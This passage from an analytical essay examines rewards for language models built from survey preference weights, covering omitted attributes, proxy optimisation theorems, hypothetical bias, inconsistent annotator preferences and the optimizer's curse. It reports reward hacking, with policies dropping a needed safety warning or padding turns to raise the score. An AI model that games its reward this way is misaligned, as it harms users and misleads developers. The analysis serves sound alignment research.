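A choice experiment avoids this problem for the listed attributes, because they vary independently. But it also matters who asks which questions. In an example from Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, medical experts ask about specialised topics, get answers full of jargon, and like jargon more than other people do. Pooled data then overstate how much most readers like jargon. In their simulation of this problem, people who cared about helpfulness wrote only ordinary requests, and people who cared about harmlessness wrote only provocative ones. All three reward models scored below 55%, barely better than chance, when tested on helpfulness for provocative requests or harmlessness for ordinary ones. A survey avoids this if it randomly assigns both the questions and the attributes of the answers to respondents.

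This protection covers only the listed attributes. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar assume that the measured factors include everything that affects people's choices, and warn that leaving one out biases the estimates. An unlisted quality does not visibly vary between the descriptions respondents choose from, but it does vary in free text, where the policy controls it.

### Two answers with the same score

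Suppose a parent asks the health assistant about a child's fever. Two answers are each 200 words long, use plain language, cite a source that supports their main advice and say when to call a doctor. Both score 1.6, even though one adds that aspirin works just as well as the recommended medicine. This advice is dangerous because aspirin can trigger a rare and sometimes fatal illness in children with a viral infection.

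The reward is the same for right and wrong answers here, so best-of-n sampling picks between them at random. Wrong answers stay about as common as before, so this is a failure to improve but not yet reward hacking.

Training worsens a quality the survey leaves out when supplying that quality lowers another part of the reward. Suppose a careful answer needs 30 extra words to warn against aspirin. The length term lowers the reward by 0.06, and no other term rewards the warning. If half of the starting model's drafts contain the warning and the drafts are otherwise alike, the highest-reward draft of 16 contains it only when all 16 do, which happens on about one in 65,000 questions.

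Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, use a general model to analyse proxies that omit some of what people value. The world has several attributes, and people want more of each. Resources are limited, so past some point an agent can raise one attribute only by lowering another. The agent's proxy includes only some of the attributes and rises with each one it includes. Their first theorem is that if optimisation settles anywhere, it settles where every omitted attribute is at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the agent could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an included attribute, which would raise the proxy further.

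Their example is a content recommender whose designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are hard, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers use the sum of revenue and engagement as the proxy.

Suppose the site starts with 3 units each of revenue and engagement and 6 each of diversity and well-being, and no attribute can fall below zero. True value starts at 18. As the proxy rises from 6 to 14.1, true value first rises to 20, when all four attributes are at 5. It then falls to 14.1, when revenue and engagement are at about 7.1 each and the other two are at zero.

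A second theorem gives conditions under which true value ends below any chosen level. Moving far enough in any direction must make the world either impossible or bad, and at least one unlisted attribute must be able to fall low enough.

Neth points out in *Against Proxy Optimization* that the theorem's conclusion depends heavily on that last condition. In one example, true value is happiness plus beauty, neither can fall below zero, and the proxy counts only happiness. Maximising the proxy produces a true value of about 4.25, which is a loss if the world starts with 3 units of each but a small gain if it starts with 2 of each. Neth also objects that the theorem excludes any case in which there is a limit to how bad things can get, although a proxy can plainly fail in those cases too.

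The damage from a survey-anchored reward therefore depends on the starting model. A reward that ignores accuracy can degrade a model that already gives accurate, careful advice more than one that gives poor advice.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also study two remedies. The first is for the agent to hold every attribute the proxy omits at its starting level, so that any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is a real gain. A KL penalty does this only crudely, because it discourages good changes in the policy's answers as well as bad ones. The second is to revise the proxy as the world changes, so that it always covers the attributes people currently gain most from improving. Under their assumptions, small steps of this kind raise true value. A single survey cannot provide these revisions, because it records only what people wanted when they took it. Once all of the model's answers cite a source, for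 example, people may care far more about something else.

### The economics of unmeasured tasks

In 1991, the economists Holmström and Milgrom reached a similar result about employees, showing that workers with several tasks shift their effort from those that are hard to measure to those that are easy to measure. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) apply Holmström and Milgrom's model to AI and acknowledge that their central result is an instance of the earlier one.

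They assume that quality has several dimensions, that the evaluation covers only some of them, that the agent responds to the evaluation, and that it has limited resources. Extra effort on any one dimension also brings diminishing returns. Let w be the true weight of a dimension, r the weight the evaluation gives it, and λ the share of the agent's behaviour that the evaluation drives, between 0 and 1. The agent then acts as if the weights were

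- λr + (1 − λ)w for a dimension that the evaluation covers
- (1 − λ)w for one that it does not cover.

The dimensions the survey leaves out therefore keep the smallest fraction of their true weight. According to Proposition 1, the agent never puts more effort into them than the ideal allocation would, and usually puts in less, so total value falls short of the ideal.

Suppose two dimensions are equally valuable but only one is measured, with w = r = 1 and quality equal to the square root of effort. The ideal is to split effort evenly between them. At λ = 0.5, the measured dimension gets 80% of the effort and true value is 5% below the ideal. At λ = 0.9, it gets 99% of the effort and true value is 23% below the ideal.

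This result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It compares the agent with the best possible allocation, not with the model before training. The formula also assumes that any behavior the evaluation doesn't drive follows people's true wishes, so an agent that ignored its reward entirely (λ = 0) would behave perfectly. The proposition shows that an agent trained on an incomplete reward falls short of the best allocation, but it doesn't show that the training makes answers worse.

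Wang and Huang claim that the result holds for any training method. One objection is that a learned reward model scores the whole text and so might cover every dimension. They reply that a single score gives the agent only one dimension of feedback, however complex the model. But a weighted sum of attributes is also a single score, so their reply gives no reason to prefer a survey. The learned model may even do better on qualities the survey omits. If human raters notice bad advice about aspirin and mark it down, the model can learn to do the same, while the four-attribute reward gives no credit for correct advice. With the survey, however, the developer has a list of the rewarded attributes and can tell in advance which qualities will go unrewarded.

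A list can also include things that people want only as a means to something else, such as a source they value because it makes correct advice more likely. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows how badly even a small reward for a means can go wrong over time. In its example, an agent gets a large reward for reaching a goal and a twentieth as much for each time step it spends at an intermediate stage. After reaching the goal, the agent must spend a long time in an ordinary state, so the policy with the highest average reward stays at the intermediate stage forever. In a long conversation scored turn by turn, an assistant rewarded for naming next steps could likewise score highest by naming more of them and never resolving the question.

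### One attribute can pay for another

Even if the attributes are right, adding them up may be the wrong way to combine them. In a sum, more of one quality can make up for less of any other. In the survey on women's health chatbots, very practical information had a slightly larger weight than complete accuracy, so a chatbot that is very practical but only at the reference level of accuracy scores higher than one that is completely accurate but only at the reference level of practicality. Some of the women may have required a certain level of accuracy to use a chatbot at all, and a weighted sum cannot represent that requirement.

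In a sum, the tenth unit of a quality also counts as much as the first, which pushes a policy to extremes. Suppose a policy can divide 10 units of effort between two qualities with weights of 1.0 and 0.9. The sum is highest when all 10 go to the first. If value grows with the logarithm of each quality instead, the best split is about 5.3 to 4.7. Small errors in the weights also do less harm with the logarithm. If the survey swapped the two weights, all the effort would move from one quality to the other under the sum, but only about half a unit would move under the logarithm.

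Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, tested a remedy of this kind. They borrowed an idea from economics: getting more of a good matters a great deal to someone who has almost none of it and very little to someone who has plenty. Their method sets a threshold for a reward, flattens gains above it and steepens losses below it. With the settings they chose, a score r above zero becomes ln(1 + r), and a score below zero becomes 2r.

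An answer that scores 4 for helpfulness and −3 for harmlessness has the same total, 1, as an answer that scores 0.5 for each. Transforming the harmlessness scores before adding changes the totals to −2 and about 0.9, so the harmful answer scores clearly lower.

They trained a language model with 2 billion parameters on learned rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness, once with a plain sum and once with the harmlessness reward transformed. A larger language model then compared the results. Leaving ties aside, it judged the model trained on the transformed reward more harmless in 75% of comparisons and more helpful in 52%. When they removed the steeper penalty for very low scores and kept the flattening, helpfulness dropped sharply because the model began to dodge questions. Removing the flattening and keeping the penalty made only a small difference. Most of the benefit therefore came from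 the penalty, which stops a high score on one quality from making up for a very low score on another.

A developer could apply the same transformation to survey weights, but would have to choose the threshold and the slopes. Maura-Rivero and colleagues chose theirs by trying several values and keeping those that won most often. A reward built this way would depend partly on survey answers and partly on choices that no respondent made.

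A survey can measure some of this directly. If it estimates a separate part-worth for each level of an attribute, it can detect diminishing returns. It can also test whether two attributes are worth more or less together than apart, but the number of pairs rises from 6 for four attributes to 190 for twenty. Preferences also depend on the task. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of conciseness, where the ideal length is shorter for a summary than for creative writing. A single length weight would be wrong for at least one of them.

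### Answers outside the surveyed range

The health reward subtracts 0.2 for every 100 words. Suppose the survey behind that weight showed answers of 100 to 400 words, and the parent receives this reply: "Rest and drink water. See a doctor if fever lasts three days, as the national health service's fever page advises." The 20-word reply loses only 0.04 for length, so with full credit for a source, plain language and a next step, it scores 1.96. A 300-word answer with the same three features scores 1.4, and the logit model predicts that 64% of people would prefer the short one.

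The survey could not have shown respondents a 20-word answer, so latent positivity fails completely here. The prediction comes from the assumption that length has a linear effect, and asking more respondents the same questions would not correct it. Shorter answers always score higher when the other attributes are equal, so training steadily pushes the policy toward the short end of the surveyed range and then past it.

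A developer could treat every answer under 100 words as if it had 100. The 20-word reply would then score 1.8, which removes the incentive to go below 100 words but gives no reason to stay above it. Penalising anything outside the surveyed range would keep the policy inside it, but would also penalise a good one-line answer to someone who asks which number to call in an emergency. A wider survey would extend the range, but might not capture how people react to a 20-word answer, because respondents would read "20 words" in a description and might not picture how little such an answer can contain.

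Many combinations inside the range are also untested. The chatbot survey showed respondents fewer than 1% of the possible chatbots, and the scores of the rest depend on the assumption that the part-worths simply add up.

### One set of weights for people who differ

A reward with a single set of weights represents the public as if everyone had the same preferences. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study the effects of this when choices depend on hidden context, their term for information that the reward model doesn't receive as input, such as the respondent's identity.

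They imagine a company that trains a college admissions assistant on its customers' choices. Most customers are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, US aid for students from low-income families. The assistant learns to leave the grants out, which slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the students who need the money.

A hypothetical example shows how a logit model produces this. Suppose information about grants is worth −1 to the 80% of customers who are well off and +10 to the other 20%. The average is +1.2, so including it does more good than harm. If two answers differed only in this information, 27% of the first group and nearly all of the second would pick the answer that included it. That is about 42% of all customers, which a single logit model converts to a part-worth of −0.34. This estimate has the wrong sign, and a larger survey would only make it more precise.

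This happens because a choice shows which option a person prefers but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward learned from pooled comparisons ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others. Their theorem assumes the reward can give every option its own score, so it doesn't apply exactly to a weighted sum, but the grant example fails in the same way. They also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data. The learned ranking does match the ranking by average utility if the differences between people follow the same well-behaved pattern for every option. The grants violate that condition because people disagree about them far more than about most other content.

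Choice experiments have an advantage here because researchers can link choices to the person who made them. In the survey on shoulder pain, each person made 12 choices. With linked choices, researchers can estimate separate weights for different groups and see, for example, that low-income students feel strongly about grants. An assistant that knows which group a user belongs to could use that group's weights.

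If one reward has to serve everybody, someone must still decide how to combine the groups. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that outputs a range of possible values for each answer, so that training can aim to raise the low end of the range. They tested this on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The test used pairs of answers to prompts that try to trick a model into giving harmful help. A standard reward model preferred the harmful answer in 25.1% of the pairs. The best model that scored answers by the low end of their range did so in 13.4%, while its accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. These figures measure how the reward models ranked answers, not how a policy trained on them would behave.

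A survey-anchored reward could copy this by scoring each answer with the weights of the group that the answer serves worst. But the result depends on where each group's zero lies, which the survey can't establish because choices reveal only differences in utility. If an answer without the grant information counts as zero for everyone, including the information puts the well-off majority at −1, lower than any other group, so the reward favors leaving it out. If an answer with the information counts as zero, leaving it out puts low-income students at −10, so the reward favors including it.

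### Whether a longer list solves the problem

The developer can reduce misspecification by adding missing qualities to the survey. After the aspirin case, for example, the developer could add "gives correct advice", and respondents would surely give it a large weight. But the extractor would then have to determine whether medical advice is correct, so part of the error would reappear as measurement error.

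The added attributes also take up respondents' time and attention. Brauner's survey platform has a limit of six attributes because people tire. Researchers can show each person a different part of a longer list, but they need many more people to do so. If the full list has 60 attributes and each choice shows 6 of them, each attribute appears in a tenth of the choices. Any given pair appears together in fewer than one choice in a hundred, so it takes a very large number of respondents to find out whether more of one quality can make up for less of another.

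Marklund and colleagues show that a reward can contain no more information about its designer's wishes than the message it was built from, in this case the survey answers. A choice between two options supplies at most one bit, so 1,000 people making 12 choices each supply at most 12,000 bits, and fewer if their answers are erratic. The same limit applies to the comparisons used to train a reward model.

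The ways an answer can be good or bad have no obvious limit. An answer can be wrong about the dose, the patient's age, the patient's other medicines, or how urgent the problem is. For assistants that use software tools, Wang and Huang argue that the number of relevant qualities grows with the number of pairs of tools, because one tool's output can be misused as another's input. If every pair matters, 10 tools bring at least 55 qualities to check and 20 tools at least 210. They conclude that the share of qualities covered shrinks toward zero unless spending on evaluation grows as fast as the number of pairs.

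Even a survey that covered every quality people care about would not rule out a terrible outcome. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, study proxies that include every attribute people care about, and rise with each one, but trade them off differently than people do. If no attribute can rise in a given state without another falling, and people would regard that state as terrible, then some proxy of this kind leads a sufficiently powerful optimiser to exactly that state. In their example, an agent runs a restaurant and cares about both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Some proxies that reward both are highest when the agent serves as many meals as possible and gives up satisfaction completely.

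In a simpler case, true value is 2a + b, the proxy is a + 2b, and there are 10 units to divide between a and b. Maximizing the proxy puts all 10 units into b, for a true value of 10, while putting them all into a would give 20. If the weights are wrong only because the survey estimated them badly, the loss counts as estimation error, so a longer list of qualities has again replaced one kind of error with another.

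Cross and colleagues stress that they prove only that such proxies exist, not that training or measurement is likely to produce one. Their proxies can also take any increasing form, so they can fail in more ways than a weighted sum can. Even a badly weighted complete list has an advantage over a short one, because the agent never gives up one quality without gaining another that people also want.

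Some omissions matter much less than others, which makes a list of practical length easier to defend. Wang and Huang note that effort on a measured quality can improve an unmeasured one as a by-product. A policy that has to find a source that really supports its advice will probably give better advice too, even if accuracy is not on the list. But the warning about aspirin takes 30 words, and a policy can satisfy all four terms of the health reward without it. The strongest candidates for the survey are qualities like this, which use up words or effort and don't improve as a by-product of anything else on the list.

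## Whether survey answers measure what people value

Even when a survey includes a quality people value, it can give that quality the wrong weight. Estimated part-worths can differ from the true ones for two reasons. Sampling noise arises because researchers question a limited number of people, and it shrinks as more people answer. Response bias arises because people overstate what they would do, react to the wording of a question, or answer without having a view. If a million respondents all overstate how much they care about sources, the estimate will be very precise but too high.

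Response bias harms a reward when it distorts some part-worths more than others, because this changes how much of one quality the policy will give up for another. If respondents exaggerated all four part-worths of the health reward by the same factor, the reward would still favor the same drafts, and a developer could offset the effect on training by adjusting the KL penalty.

### What people say they would pay

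Economists have mostly measured response bias in money. Hypothetical bias is the difference between what people choose or offer to pay in a survey and what they do when the choice is real. Researchers measure it by asking what people would pay for something, selling the same thing for real money, and comparing the two amounts. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005) covers 83 such comparisons from 28 studies. The median ratio of stated to actual value was 1.35. A few extreme cases, including one with a ratio of 25, pulled the mean up to 2.60.

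Other reviews give different averages. Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, found that people overstated what they would pay by 21% on average across 115 comparisons. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias* reports a factor of two from 462 observations, and Kanya and colleagues (2019) found an average ratio of 3.2 across 159 comparisons, with individual ratios from 0.7 to 11.8. The type of good may explain part of the spread. Schmidt and Bijmolt covered only private goods, while Murphy and colleagues also included public goods, for which they found weak evidence of a larger bias.

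If survey respondents overstate how much they would pay, this does not necessarily distort a reward for text based on their answers. In the survey on women's health chatbots, complete accuracy was worth about 9.9 yuan a month. If cost mattered twice as much to the women when they actually had to pay, that figure would drop to about 4.9 yuan. But the weight of accuracy relative to practicality would stay the same, and a reward without a price term depends only on such relative weights.

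More worryingly, Murphy and colleagues also found that the overstatement grew with the amount stated, which suggests that the bias is uneven. Their model predicts that a stated value of $10 is almost accurate, but that $21.50 is 1.5 times the real value and $32.50 is twice the real value. If respondents state values of $32.50 for one thing and $10 for another, the first seems 3.25 times as valuable. The predicted real values are $16.25 and about $10, so the first would really be only about 1.6 times as valuable.

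If people judge the attributes of a text as they judge goods, a survey exaggerates the largest part-worths most, and those influence training the most. The evidence is indirect because it comes from comparing different goods in different studies. Some of the pattern may also be chance, since a study whose stated values happen to be too high will tend to show a large ratio of stated to actual value.

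The reviews disagree on whether choice experiments suffer less from hypothetical bias than direct questions about price. Many marketing researchers expect them to, because respondents weigh several attributes at once, as they would in a shop. Murphy and colleagues found less bias in choice-based formats, but they grouped conjoint analysis with yes-or-no questions, referendums and payment cards. Schmidt and Bijmolt compared direct questions with indirect methods, mainly conjoint analysis, and found that the indirect methods overstated real values by 10 percentage points more. Their comparison is closer to the survey behind a survey-anchored reward, and it gives no reason to think that the choice format itself removes the bias.

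### Predicting what people do

Health researchers have tested choice experiments by using the estimated weights to predict what people will do and then checking what they did. *How well do discrete choice experiments predict health choices?* (Quaife, Terris-Prestholt and colleagues, 2018) pooled six such studies. The models correctly predicted the choices of 88% of people who took up a treatment or service (the sensitivity) but only 34% of those who declined (the specificity). Most of the wrong predictions were therefore of people who seemed willing in the survey and then did not act.

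A newer synthesis by Zhang, Ho and colleagues (2025), *Prediction accuracy of discrete choice experiments in health-related research*, pools ten studies and gives a sensitivity of 89% and a specificity of 52%. The improvement depends heavily on three studies that share an author, and without them specificity is 39%.

High sensitivity can also be easy to achieve. In one of the ten studies, on bowel cancer screening in the Netherlands, the model predicted the behaviour of 568 people with 90% accuracy. But 520 of them took part, so predicting that everyone would take part would have been 92% accurate.

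Errors of this kind matter less for a reward than for a health service planning its capacity, because a reward compares answers and does not need to predict whether people will act at all. The review by Zhang and colleagues includes a more relevant test, in which Dutch patients chose between hospitals. The survey weights predicted that 53.6% of cataract patients would choose a hospital known for high-quality care, but only 34.4% did. For breast cancer surgery, the predicted share for the highest-quality hospital was 58.5% and the actual share was 21.7%. Most of these patients went to nearby hospitals.

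Patients may overstate in surveys how much they care about quality and understate how much they care about distance. If respondents do the same with text, they will overstate their interest in sources and understate their dislike of length. But the patients' choice of hospital may not show what they valued either, since some may not have known which hospital was better or may have followed a doctor's advice. Zhang and colleagues give the example of people who commit in advance to giving up smoking and then have a cigarette when the moment comes. A developer who corrected the survey to match behaviour would give more weight to the desire for a cigarette and less to the wish to quit. For an assistant meant to serve people's considered wishes, the survey answer may be the better guide, so not every gap between stated and actual choices is an error in the reward.

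A reward depends on the trade-offs between attributes, but none of the 14 studies that Zhang and colleagues reviewed tested whether those trade-offs were right. The best evidence comes from Switzerland, where some municipalities used to decide by referendum whether to grant citizenship to individual foreign residents. Voters received a short official description of each applicant. *Validating Vignette and Conjoint Survey Experiments Against Real-World Behavior* (Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto, 2015) compared the effect of each applicant attribute in those votes with its effect in surveys of the same population. When respondents compared two invented applicants side by side, the effects estimated from the survey were on average within two percentage points of those in the real votes.

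Part-worths can therefore match real trade-offs closely. But the Swiss voters decided from written lists of attributes much like those in the survey, whereas someone reading a health answer sees whole paragraphs.

### Answers with no preference behind them

Hypothetical bias is an error in reporting a preference, but sometimes people may have no preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that developers have spent years improving how they combine human judgements but hardly any time checking whether those judgements are preferences. They draw on older survey research. In 1964 Philip Converse found that many people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. Later work showed that people often construct a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. For instance,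 they choose differently when given a 90% survival rate than when given the equivalent 10% mortality rate.

Ghafouri and colleagues sort the responses of annotators, the people who rate answers for AI training, into four categories:

- non-attitudes, where the person has no preference and answers only because the task demands it
- constructed preferences, which depend on what seems important at that moment
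- measurement artifacts, such as a rating from someone who misread the task
- genuine preferences, which stay broadly the same over time and across equivalent wordings.

Ghafouri and colleagues searched two public datasets for pairs of similar items that the same person had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the two ratings differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, people rated chatbot answers, and in PluriHarms, they rated how harmful various requests were, both on scales of about 100 points. In PRISM, 19.9% of 683 pairs were inconsistent, and in PluriHarms, 35.7% of 673 were. One person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated the harm of one request for help in sabotaging a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and a reworded version at 0.

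The PluriHarms figure overstates the problem because some of the paired requests did differ in how harmful they were. Among the pairs that Ghafouri and colleagues judged equivalent, 29% of the ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30.

They also classified the 44 cases in PRISM in which a person gave inconsistent ratings to the same answer to the same prompt. They attributed 57% to non-attitudes and 32% to constructed preferences. They classified partly by content, counting every inconsistency on generic material such as greetings as a non-attitude, so the split between categories is less certain than the inconsistency itself.

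The logit model already largely allows for erratic answers if they are random. Suppose 30% of respondents to the health survey choose by coin flip and the rest follow the true part-worths. The estimated weight of a source drops from 1.0 to 0.67 and that of plain language from 0.6 to 0.41. Their ratio hardly changes, so the trade-offs in the reward stay nearly the same.

The result is different if people without a preference all follow the same cue. Suppose the 30% always choose the answer with a source because it sounds more responsible. The estimated weight of a source then rises from 1.0 to 1.46, so people appear to care strongly about sources. Adding respondents doesn't correct the estimate, because 30% of them would still follow the cue.

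Ghafouri and colleagues find signs that real inconsistency also goes with ratings that lean in one direction. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings 13.2 points lower on average than the more consistent half. Removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of the requests. Part of the link between consistency and higher ratings may come from the scale itself, since anyone who rates almost everything near 100 will look consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether filtering or reweighting the annotators would produce a better reward model.

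Researchers can easily test for these problems in a choice experiment by repeating a question later in the survey, reversing the order of the options or rewording an attribute, and checking whether the choices change. Such tests cannot reveal that people understand a term differently, because someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" will answer consistently. Specific attributes are less prone to this problem than a general rating, because "names a next step" leaves less room for interpretation than "helpful", which most RLHF annotators have to judge.

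### Whose preferences a learned reward model reflects

The alternative to a survey also has biases, and they are harder to see. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) compared seven open reward models with the opinions of surveyed groups. For each multiple-choice question, Elle scored every answer with each reward model, converted the scores into shares, and compared these with the shares of people who chose each answer. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the models' agreement with all PRISM respondents taken together ranged from 0.732 to 0.930.

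These overall figures depend partly on the range of a model's scores. Multiplying all its scores by ten would make the shares more extreme and change the match, even though the answers would stay in the same order. Comparing groups is more informative. On questions from US opinion surveys, the models tended to match the same groups best, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The best match was with people from the American South with less formal education. Telling a model which group to represent did not reliably improve its match with that group.

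Most of Elle's data date from the third quarter of 2024, so newer reward models may differ. The audit was possible only because surveys had recorded what various groups think. With a survey-anchored reward, researchers can choose a representative sample or reweight an unbalanced one, but neither step stops respondents from exaggerating or inventing their answers.

### Kidney exchange

Researchers have tried putting weights from a survey into an algorithm that decides which patients receive a kidney. Many patients have a relative who is willing to donate a kidney but is incompatible. A kidney exchange arranges swaps among these pairs, so that each patient receives a kidney from another patient's relative. An algorithm searches for the set of swaps that allows the most transplants. If several sets tie, the exchange needs a rule for choosing between them.

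Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2018), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, based this rule on a survey. They first asked people which facts about patients should count, then described patients by three attributes: age (30 or 70), drinking (rare or heavy) and general health (no other major problems, or skin cancer in remission). These give eight patient profiles and 28 pairs. Respondents chose who in each pair should receive a kidney, and the team used the Bradley–Terry model to turn the choices into a score for each profile.

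The algorithm used the scores only to break ties between sets with the maximum number of transplants. In simulations, this clearly changed which kinds of patients received kidneys compared with using no priorities. But the exact scores mattered little as long as the order of the eight profiles stayed the same.

Later studies raised doubts about the answers themselves. In *On the Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues asked people who should get a kidney, repeating the same questions in ten sessions over two weeks. On controversial cases, participants changed their answers 10% to 18% of the time on average, and more often when they found the decision difficult. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani and colleagues interviewed 20 people about their reasons. Participants weighed the patients' attributes differently,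 simplified the decision with rules of thumb, and sometimes changed their minds or lacked confidence. A weighted sum of the attributes might still predict many of their choices, but it does not describe how they reached them.

Two features of the kidney exchange limit the damage such errors can do. First, the attributes come from patient records, so the system needs no extractor to interpret text. A patient might lie about drinking, but the algorithm cannot alter the record. Second, the algorithm must choose among patients who are already waiting. If the survey overstates how much people care about youth, younger patients win more ties, but the algorithm cannot produce more young patients. A language model can produce more of an overvalued attribute, because it writes the text that the reward scores.

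### How a policy amplifies an overvalued attribute

Suppose respondents exaggerate their interest in sources, so the survey estimates a part-worth of 1.0 for a source when the true value is 0.5. Suppose also that citing and explaining a source takes 300 words, for which the health reward subtracts 0.6. Adding the source then raises the reward by 0.4, even though it makes the answer worse by 0.1 under the true weights.

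If 10% of the starting model's answers include such a source and the answers are otherwise alike, the best policy under a KL penalty of strength 0.25 includes one in 35% of its answers. At a strength of 0.1, the share is 86%, and the average reward is 0.30 higher than the starting model's while true value is 0.08 lower. With the correct weights, training at a strength of 0.1 would have cut the share to 4%.

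If the survey gives one attribute too much weight and another too little, training increases the first and reduces the second. Both changes widen the gap between reward and true value, so the errors add up. In McFadden's forecast for BART, where the travellers' options were fixed, the errors partly cancelled.

A biased weight does no harm if it leads to the same decision as the true one. If the source took only 100 words, adding it would be worthwhile under either weight, and the bias would only inflate the score. Similarly, changing the scores in the kidney exchange rarely altered the outcome if the profiles stayed in the same order. The risk is greatest for attributes whose true benefit is close to the harm from added length or from losses in other qualities, because a small bias can then reverse the decision.

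### Asking how much better an answer is

Most feedback for AI training records only which of two answers is better. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) argue in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that this is the wrong kind of data because it cannot show which improvements matter most. In their example, one model avoids a dangerous medical error on one question, while another has slightly better style on two others. Counting wins favours the second model, although the first is far more valuable.

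Their main theorem is that no training method that uses only such comparisons can always choose the best available model. The proof uses two models that differ on two prompts, with model A better on the first and model B better on the second. Two developers agree about which answer is better on each prompt, but one cares more about the first prompt and the other about the second. Their comparison data are identical, so any method that relies only on these data chooses the same model for both developers, which is the wrong model for one of them.

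The theorem assumes that each comparison is between two answers to the same prompt, and that the method has to work for every possible preference and every set of available models. The theorem would not matter if one available model were best on every prompt, but in practice training involves trade-offs. When Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 validation examples during a standard training run, 27% ended with a worse training loss than at the start, although the average improved.

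RLHF estimates how much better an answer is from how often people choose it. But nearly everyone would prefer to have a spelling mistake corrected or dangerous medical advice removed, so the Bradley–Terry model gives both improvements about the same value. Most datasets also include only one judgement for each pair, so they do not show how often people would choose each answer.

A choice experiment avoids part of this problem. Respondents have to give up one attribute to get another, so their choices show trade-offs within a single type of answer. They do not show whether a source matters more for a question about drug doses than for one about the history of aspirin, and the health reward's value of 1.0 for both is an assumption. The survey could measure this by letting people choose between two assistants, one better on doses and one better on history. Adding a price to each option would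 also put the questions on a common scale.

Whitfill and Slocum asked labelers which of two answers they preferred and the most they would pay to get it instead of the other. Some labelers instead valued each improvement relative to a reference improvement set at 1. The dataset has more than 25,000 judgements. Labelers reported that naming an amount took only 6% to 10% longer than choosing alone. A second theorem shows that training on the amounts selects the best available model if the data cover every prompt and every pair of answers, the stated amounts are accurate, and an extra dollar is always worth the same to a given labeler.

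In the first experiment, the two candidate models differed on only three prompts, so labelers could say which model they preferred overall. Whitfill and Slocum compared a method that uses the stated amounts with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The method with amounts chose the model labelers preferred in 90.3% of 401 cases, and DPO did so in 83.3%. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, the method with amounts chose the preferred model 91.7% of the time and DPO 33.3%.

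The second experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter language model, using a reward model as the source of true values. Training on the exact differences in value led to a 50% higher average true reward than training on wins and losses. This shows how much the extra information could help, but the simulated labels contained no human error.

With the human labels, the gains were smaller. The method with amounts favoured the preferred answer in 51.6% of held-out pairs, against 51.1% for DPO. With pairs weighted by the stated amount, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%. DPO did better on pairs that differed mainly in style, at 66.7% against 55.6%. The method with amounts was thus less accurate on style but more accurate on the differences that labelers valued more, as it should be if the amounts are right.

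The amounts were hypothetical, because no labeler paid anything. Whitfill and Slocum justify this by citing Murphy and colleagues for the view that real and hypothetical payments don't differ greatly. The median ratio of hypothetical to real payments, 1.35, supports that view, but the mean of 2.60 and the growth of the bias with the stated value do not. Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeler's amounts by that person's standard deviation, which removes any exaggeration that inflates all of them by the same factor. It doesn't remove exaggeration by a factor that grows with the amount, and the largest amounts have the most influence on training.

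The judgements also came from only five labelers, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, who agreed about 67% of the time on a separate test set. So the dataset measures how strongly a few people prefer one answer to another, not what the public values. The reward still comes from a neural network that scores whole texts. A labeler who offers five dollars for an answer does not say whether the money is for the source, the plain language or the confident tone, so the network can learn to reward any of them.

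## Sampling noise and the search for the highest score

Sampling noise would remain even if every respondent understood the questions and answered honestly. Its errors are as likely to be positive as negative, so they average out for a text picked at random, but not for one that a policy picks for its high score.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the option with the highest estimate is on average worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. Suppose three options are all worth zero, and an analyst estimates each one with an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate then averages 0.85. With 30 options, it averages about 2, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

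The optimizer's curse weakens when one option is better than the others, because luck then decides the choice less often. If the true values lie 1 apart, the winner's estimate is too high by 0.54 on average, and the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time. If they lie 3 apart, the average overestimate falls to 0.07, and the analyst picks the best option 98% of the time. These numbers come from a correction by Smith and Winkler (2007). The original paper reported 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of an error in the simulation.

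### Many separate errors or three shared ones

A policy can gain more from sampling noise when it has more separate errors to search through. At one extreme, a reward model makes an independent error on every text. Suppose these errors are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 0.5, and the model scores 256 equally good drafts. The largest of the 256 errors averages 2.83 standard deviations, so the top score overstates the draft's value by about 1.4 on average. With a million drafts, the average overstatement is about 2.4, and it keeps growing without limit as more drafts are added.

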